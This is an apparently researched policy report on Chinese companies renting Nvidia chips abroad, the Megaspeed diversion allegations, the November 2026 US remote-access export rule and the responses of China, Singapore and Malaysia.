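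Other reporting supports the general claim that Moonshot relied on chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that such chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes how Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity in early November 2026 from European "neoclouds", young companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Two people told The Information that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia later that month, after BIS announced its new rule. These reports don't confirm the claim about Thailand, but they make a rental there more plausible.

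Bloomberg also obtained documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. This time Moonshot responded, and it disputes the documents. If they are genuine, renting the servers would not necessarily make the deal legal, because someone first had to bring banned chips into China. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far fewer than the large overseas leases.

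### American cloud companies

Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips well before these cases. In 2024 The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers, including AI startups, Nvidia servers in data centers outside China. Many smaller cloud companies in the United States, Europe and Asia offered the same service. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, later told the Wall Street Journal that the practice was "something we were consistently concerned about".

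The 2024 report described services that any business could sign up for, but by 2026 the deals had grown, and Datasection and Aolani were buying thousands of chips largely for one customer. American companies were still involved. The largest project in one estimate of rented capacity is a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle in Johor, a Malaysian state near Singapore.

The law has also changed. The November rule requires a license starting at the equivalent of about 330 B200 chips, according to Cornelißen, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be more than 100 times that size.

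### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. BIS did not quantify the rentals when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI tracks who owns the world's AI chips, but it counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so its data doesn't identify Chinese renters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes separate data on who uses the chips, which covers five American developers.

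Two rough estimates date from the first half of 2026. Both are in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers relative to an Nvidia H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, estimates a total of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The author listed known and suspected projects and gave each a range of possible sizes. For a few, such as one by the Chinese company INF Tech, he had confirmed chip counts and could use a narrow range. For data centers in America, Europe and other parts of Asia, he relied on tender documents and news reports. He added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A program then drew a random value from each range and added them up, repeating this many times to produce a spread of totals.

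The method is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the ranges the author chose. ChinaTalk calls this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties". Its estimate of smuggled chips uses the same technique, and news of a single smuggling case raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

The leases with published numbers account for only about an eighth of ChinaTalk's median estimate. ByteDance's 36,000 planned chips and Datasection's 15,000 come to roughly 128,000 H100-equivalents, assuming ByteDance's plan went ahead in full and Tencent rented everything Datasection had. The rest of the estimate comes from projects with less certain sizes, especially the one with Oracle, and from the allowance for unknown rentals.

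King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets bounds instead. Her lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from rentals reported by journalists and other public sources. Her upper bound is about 9 million. To reach it, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and removing capacity set aside for leading American AI developers leaves 11 million. She gets to the final figure after sorting through a group of smaller buyers.

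Chinese companies would have to rent every chip available on the world market to reach that upper bound, so it is a poor guide to how many they actually rent. King's main conclusion is that the amount is unknown, though she thinks it is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. It could easily be higher, because customers avoid publicity, or lower, because news reports can include planned but unfinished clusters.

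King points out that her lower bound and ChinaTalk's median are fairly close, but both rely partly on the same news reports. A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's total computing power from the needs of its AI companies. It arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the total the first article got by counting chips. That agreement is mildly reassuring about the total, but it doesn't test the rented share, because an error there could cancel out an error in the estimate for smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

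The cloud companies could answer much of the question, but when ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers how much of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, none would say.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign data centers. This seems wrong for a run that fits inside one data center, where the chips exchange results with one another and not with China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models this way. The doubt makes more sense for the million or so H100-equivalents as a whole, which are spread across many buildings in several countries. A developer could not simply combine them for one training run.

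## What is Megaspeed accused of, and why does it matter for renting?

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia and rented computing power to Alibaba. The rental could be legal, but US authorities are investigating a separate allegation that some of the chips themselves went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, citing a risk of diversion.

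### A new company with billions in chips

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). In March 2023 it took its current name, and its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le. By November, an entity owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong (or James Tan), held the shares. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the second sale, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

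Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia that Bloomberg gathered. More than half were Blackwells. The total is almost four times the size of the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia.

Reuters has since reviewed internal Megaspeed records with a much larger total, $13.3 billion across 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. But that total mixes purchases with deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so the customs figure is the better guide to what arrived.

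Who controlled Megaspeed matters because the 2023 license requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. But Senator Cotton's office, relaying a New York Times investigation in October 2025, wrote that Megaspeed's executives lived mostly in China, with Tan in Shanghai. The US and Singaporean governments both describe Alice Huang as chief executive in June 2025, long after the shares had passed to Tan. If investigators concluded that Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China, its suppliers would have needed licenses even for chips that never left Malaysia.

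### The arrangement with Alibaba

Alibaba accessed Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company. Alibaba ultimately owns the Cayman Islands entity that controls the shell, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web describes. The shell is almost certainly Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary in Megaspeed's records. Apex was probably Megaspeed's most important customer. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Alibaba as the primary customer. The analysts could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service for testing, which would make sense if the company served a few large clients rather than the public.

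Like other rentals, the arrangement could be legal because Megaspeed owned the chips and Apex paid to use them. Alibaba would still have needed a license to buy the chips through the companies in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, but those companies kept its name off the contracts.

Besides its monthly payments, Apex paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, or about $3.4 million each, according to an entry from March 2025. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 Blackwell systems at about $3.2 million each, plus extra components. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware, which would help explain how Megaspeed could buy so much with so little cash.

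Two of the purchases also seem to match Apex's contracts. Speedmatrix recorded an order for 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, and an Apex agreement covers 2,248 "computing modules". Another Apex agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The 249 Blackwell systems would provide exactly that much if each is a 72-chip GB300 rack, which runs at 180 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. Megaspeed was apparently buying particular machines to rent to Alibaba. This supports the lawful explanation for those orders, but Reuters could not establish which transactions were fulfilled.

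Speedmatrix had also pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex with billions of dollars. The deposits make this more plausible.

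Financing the chips would not necessarily make the rental illegal. A lender with a claim on a machine does not own it, and Apex could get its deposit back. But AsiaOne notes that the 2023 rules were meant to curb shipments of chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms, and a customer that pays for the machines, reserves them for years and holds a claim on them is close to being the buyer. If Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took possession of advanced chips, that transfer would need a license.

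### The evidence that chips went to China

The allegation of diversion began with a mismatch in chip counts. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Nvidia replied that it had inspected the sites several times and accounted for all the chips. Both statements can be right only if they cover different dates or sites. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

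According to Senator Cotton's office, The New York Times had earlier reported that US officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. A smuggler might keep chips in boxes to ship them elsewhere, but an honest operator might also do so while waiting for a building to get power.

The Financial Times reported that a network of companies linked to Alice Huang allegedly helped smuggle Nvidia chips through several Southeast Asian countries, and that sellers in China charged several times the original price. It is still unclear how the chips are supposed to have reached China and how many did, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026).

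The most concrete evidence appeared on November 27, 2026, when Bloomberg reported Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center tied to Alice Huang, a story carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). According to *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report, a Shanghai company called Shuoyao had offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the rack's serial number appeared in filings to Chinese regulators. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server at its facility when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

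Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once argued that such systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The filings suggest that at least one reached China anyway, and supplying it there without a US license would have been illegal. But the filings don't establish that Megaspeed sent it. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, and Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. One rack holds only 72 chips, while Megaspeed imported 136,000.

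The internal records that Reuters described on December 1 contain no sign of hardware reaching China, but they do not identify the end users of the computing power.

### The investigations in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. The companies had sent the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone then moved them elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. This account comes from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

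In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role at Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

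The finding about Alice Huang does not clear the company or establish where the servers went. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for false statements that broke Singaporean law. They also needed records from abroad, but the ministry complained that Supermicro, an American server supplier, had cooperated only to a limited extent and that US authorities had given little help despite repeated requests.

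The US investigation began earlier. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and, in May 2025, asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. On June 24, 2025, US officials carried out a check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

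Speedmatrix ordered 249 Blackwell systems in July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision. It ordered them from Aivres, the American server company that was also due to equip ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. If Aivres delivered the systems, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not keep its chips from Megaspeed. Nvidia has since said that it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

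Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department paused its inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a Justice Department request, which fits the joint statement better. Both could be true if the lawyer's intervention led to the request. As of November 11, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

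Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that media claims about it lack verifiable evidence. It said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate internally, that it had cooperated with US inspections, and that Alice Huang had left on August 30, 2025. It did not address specific allegations.

### The events of November 2026

The case became a crisis for Nvidia after the New York Times reported on October 29 that US intelligence sources suspected Alice Huang of spying for China and steering chips there. Attorney General Todd Blanche later said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and the Chinese government denies that she was. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 over his relationship with her. The new US rule on remote access took effect on November 19.

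Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. The same day, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that suppliers need a license to deal with. The license requirement covers every item under US export rules, and BIS will deny applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

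Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, gives the reason as suspected diversion to China. BIS was more cautious. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not assert that any had occurred. Alibaba disputed the listing of Apex and said Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

The listing can hurt a lawful rental business as well as a smuggling operation. Without licenses, Megaspeed cannot lawfully buy more US-controlled chips, or the controlled spare parts and software it needs to maintain the chips it already has.

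### How inspectors could tell a rental from a diversion

Megaspeed owned the chips and did not name its customers, so its business could look much the same to outsiders whether it rented out all its chips or sent some to China. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the chips are and who uses them.

Inspectors can visit the data centers and compare the chips' serial numbers with the sellers' and customs records. Counting chips is not enough because an operator could show the same servers at two sites on different days. Inspectors also have to account for every imported chip, including those in boxes, and return without much warning. In the case of the Shanghai rack, one serial number in a filing pointed reporters to a particular manufacturer.

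Another check is to compare the number of chips with the electricity available to run them. A modern Nvidia chip needs roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 136,000 of them would need about 175 to 245 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed's records include a contract for 96 megawatts in Malaysia and a proposal for another 100, due in 2026. If an operator had imported many more chips than its buildings could power, it would have to explain where the rest were.

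Timing a chip's replies to a server could also show roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometers away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. The chip would need a secure way to prove its identity, or another machine could reply in its place. A missing reply would not prove that a chip had been smuggled, because it might still be in its box.

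None of these methods identifies the customer, so the operator would have to disclose who rents the chips, including the parent company behind any intermediary, and how much capacity each customer uses. Inspectors could then compare the contracts with the installed hardware, much as the Apex agreements can be compared with Speedmatrix's orders. A large stock of chips with no paying user would be a reason to investigate further.

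The checks would have to continue for as long as the operator owned the chips. Bridge Data Centres, a Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed's, ended its contract with the company and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware. Any Megaspeed servers in that building would have had to move, and an earlier inspection would not show where they went.

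## What did the US rule of November 2026 change?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not ban such rentals, and small ones need no license. The rule also requires a license for shipping the same chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them.

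The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on November 16 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Following a presidential order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it still means the same kind of chips.

### Which rentals need a license?

Since 2023, BIS has required a license to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent. The new rule extends this test to a data center's customers. A license is required if the data center will provide more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

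A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as a Chinese customer. The rule also covers indirect access, so it still applies when an operator supplies a Chinese company through an intermediary.

The data center's own location makes little difference. The rule mainly concerns data centers that serve customers from arms-embargoed nations but are located elsewhere. The summary introducing *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead places the data centers in the embargoed nations.

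Suppliers need the license only if they have "knowledge" of the intended use. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to find out who owns or controls their customers.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Under US export law, using an item for a new purpose can count as a transfer even if the item doesn't move. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 B200 chips for European customers and in 2027 wants to rent them to ByteDance. The operator needs a license first. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even for an owner who had no part in the original sale.

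Buying servers made outside the United States doesn't avoid the rule either. Controlled American parts normally don't make a foreign product subject to US export controls if they make up a small enough share of its value. The rule removes that allowance when a company knows the chips are for a restricted use.

BIS wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, so a customer that only runs models to answer users' questions can also push a data center over the threshold. But the rule does not control the finished model. BIS has now formally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model on lawfully rented chips can still copy the model to China.

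The rule also seems to leave out rentals inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them, but only the House had passed it by mid-November (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Associated Press).

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP is peak speed multiplied by bit length. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. The threshold then works out as follows:

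12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200 chips

These results agree with press estimates. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data. TPP doesn't count these higher speeds, and someone who used them by mistake would calculate a threshold of half as many chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the threshold. BIS uses whichever bit length gives a chip its highest TPP, and Nvidia considerably raised the 4-bit speed of its GB300 systems. A rack of 72 chips reaches roughly 1,100 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, or about 4.4 million TPP, so two racks stay under the threshold and three exceed it.

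DeepSeek's V3 shows roughly what a company can do with that much computing power. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, so the cluster had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. According to the company's technical report, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 760 chips. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model like V3 abroad, though slowly, without the operator needing this license. But V3 dates from 2024, and today's leading models generally need far more computing power.

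#### Adding up customers and sites

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 200 B200 chips in Johor and 200 in Singapore has 7.2 million TPP at each site. If both sites serve Chinese customers and the operator runs them as one system, they count as 14.4 million TPP and need a license.

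It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers, though a cautious operator would. Suppose four unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 B200s in the same building. Each gets 3.6 million TPP, but together they get 14.4 million. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest, which makes more sense if the combined total counts.

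The rule may leave a gap in the reverse case, where a single Chinese company rents 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators and each operator stays below the threshold. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because connecting the ten sites for one training run would probably make them linked data centers. It would work much better for inference, which doesn't need such connections. In practice, the rule probably restricts training more than inference, even though it covers both.

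### The exemption and the review of applications

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which product an online shop displays or which video a social media app plays next. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system, and to Alibaba's online shops.

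But both companies also develop large language models, which can run on the same chips. A company could rent 5,000 chips for video recommendations and use some of them to train a chatbot. The operator might not notice, since it normally doesn't need to know what its customers run. To rely on the exemption safely, the operator would probably have to put the permitted use in the contract and find a way to check that the customer keeps to it.

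When a rental needs a license, BIS will review the application case by case. This is more lenient than its policy for Chinese-owned companies that want to buy advanced chips outside China, whose applications face a presumption of denial. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted a similar case-by-case policy for sales to China of less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, but the new rule also allows this kind of review for rentals of the more powerful Blackwell chips.

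The rule's effect therefore depends on how many licenses BIS grants. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese companies will face delays and paperwork but keep their computing power. If it rejects most of them, the rule will come close to banning large rentals.

### The license for five countries

BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it now requires a license for advanced chips going to any of them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier license requirements for several other groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

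Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the license for the five countries, as long as BIS gets regular reports on the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*. This exception doesn't cover the license for serving Chinese customers. An American cloud company can ship chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but needs one if it plans to rent 5,000 of them to ByteDance.

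The table shows how both requirements apply in some simplified cases. In each case, the operator is ordering new chips, has only the customers shown, and does not qualify for the recommender exemption.

| Operator and location | Customers and chips | License for serving Chinese customers | License for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | European companies, 5,000 B200s | No | Yes |
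| Malaysian company in Malaysia | ByteDance, 5,000 B200s | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | American companies, 5,000 B200s | No | No, with reports |
| American company in Malaysia | ByteDance, 5,000 B200s | Yes | No, with reports |
| Japanese company in Japan | Tencent, 5,000 B200s | Yes | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese startup, 100 B200s | No | No |

The country requirement prevents an obvious way of evading the customer requirement. Without it, a Malaysian operator could say that its chips were for European customers, and the supplier could ship them without asking BIS. Now BIS sees the order before the chips ship. Part of the burden falls on operators with no Chinese customers, which have to wait for a license that a nearby American competitor does not need.

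### What happens to existing rentals?

Data centers that provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies before the rule's publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS requires them to have the license by that date, so an operator that applies in February may be too late.

The stated penalty for missing the deadline is unusual. BIS says that data centers that miss it will "face future export restrictions", but doesn't specify which. It may have chosen this wording because continuing an existing rental involves no new shipment or change of use, so it is harder to treat as a violation. The threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs, though it will still want spare parts.

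Operators deciding whether to apply for a license also have to consider BIS's disputed assertions about the legal status of earlier projects with Chinese customers. An operator that applies discloses its existing Chinese customers to BIS, which could draw attention to any projects that BIS believes already broke the rules. Not applying is also risky, because the operator would pass the February deadline without a license.

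The rule gives a separate 30-day grace period to qualifying shipments that were already on their way. Anyone can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could revise the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important topics. Comments close four weeks before the deadline for existing rentals, so operators can't count on BIS changing the rule in time.

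### Who wrote the rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own regulations. But BIS announced in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had ordered and written this one. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

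The administration was divided over sales of advanced chips abroad. The Commerce Department had shelved earlier drafts of such restrictions. In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to CNN reporting cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). BIS may have worded the press release to distance itself from a rule it had not wanted, although nobody at BIS has said so on the record.

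The scandal over Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Huang resigned four days before the announcement, which made the rule look like a reaction to the scandal, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by Wiley's lawyers, describes the rule as "long-awaited", and Chinese companies were already rushing to reserve chips before Huang resigned because they expected new limits.

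The unusual authorship probably doesn't weaken the rule legally, since BIS issued it under its own name as part of its own regulations. It could matter more in practice, because BIS handles the license applications, and officials who didn't help write the rule will have to decide what its vaguer terms mean.

### Can BIS enforce it?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports these figures and notes that the rule's impact will depend on how thoroughly the United States enforces it.

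An operator can easily count the chips it rents out, but finding out who ultimately owns a customer is harder, especially if the customer is a shell company in Singapore with a parent in the Cayman Islands. Operators also have a financial reason not to investigate closely. BIS has to rely on them to report honestly about customers in countries where American officials can't freely inspect data centers.

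BIS does have some leverage. Operators depend on Nvidia for new chips, and Nvidia needs licenses from BIS. BIS has also threatened import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. It can put individual companies on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed a week after announcing the rule.

The rule may already have had some effect, since Moonshot reportedly dropped its Indonesian deal after the announcement. Large companies with long contracts have until February to show what they will do.

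### How did China respond?

China's Commerce Ministry said on November 17 that it strongly opposed the rule and would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. It argued that the rule went against agreements between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping and put the global chip supply at risk, and it asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*).

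The United States did persist, and the rule took effect two days later. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until November 27, and could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire. Instead, the ministry extended it on November 24. These minerals go into chips and military equipment, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

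Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told reporters that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, but might still act. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the wider trade truce and could escalate if Washington went further. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return to Nvidia on November 23, but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. All three comments come from The Straits Times and are consistent with Beijing waiting to see how strictly BIS applies the rule.

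### How did Singapore and Malaysia respond?

Neither government openly defied the rule. In a statement dated November 16, Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*).

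Singapore also wanted to protect its own supply of chips. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the United States check how companies there use AI chips. Such checks could make enforcement much easier, because BIS would not have to depend only on what operators told it.

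Malaysia has more to lose if Chinese demand falls. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani nevertheless said on November 18 that operators should comply. His government asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

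After BIS blacklisted companies in Malaysia, the Malaysian government also began preparing an advisory for data center operators, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) in The Business Times. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks in Johor and that projects counting on Chinese AI companies as customers were in danger. Even an operator that expects to get a license may find it harder to borrow until it has one.

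### Could Washington suspend the rule?

The Straits Times' account of November 25 mentions no suspension or amendment of the rule, even though Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen the week before. They were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Important parts of their trade truce, including tariff relief and China's pause on further rare earth controls, expire on January 10, 2027, more than a month before operators need licenses for existing rentals. The two governments therefore have time to bargain over the rule before its main deadline.

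In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to many of their subsidiaries, but it suspended that rule for a year in November, after Trump and Xi agreed on the truce. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, the day those parts of the truce expire. BIS could suspend the remote access rule in the same way, but that rule followed a spy scandal and a Republican defeat in the midterm elections, both of which strengthened the politicians who want tighter controls on China.

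## What is DeepSeek building in Inner Mongolia?

DeepSeek reportedly plans a data center campus in Ulanqab that would eventually draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips would provide part of its computing power. Their combined theoretical peak would be about 160 exaflops (160 million trillion operations per second) using 8-bit numbers. The first part of the campus is due to open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, but it already uses Huawei Ascend 950-series chips to answer users' requests.

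### The site and the opening date

The opening date comes from Bloomberg's first report on the campus, published in July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, two people said DeepSeek was pushing to have at least part of the capacity running by the opening date. Oladimeji (2026) gives the same dates in English. DeepSeek would build its own facility and lease more capacity from other companies, but it is unclear whether the leased part counts toward the gigawatt. No Chinese company yet operates a data center nearly that large, though American companies have projects of three and five gigawatts.

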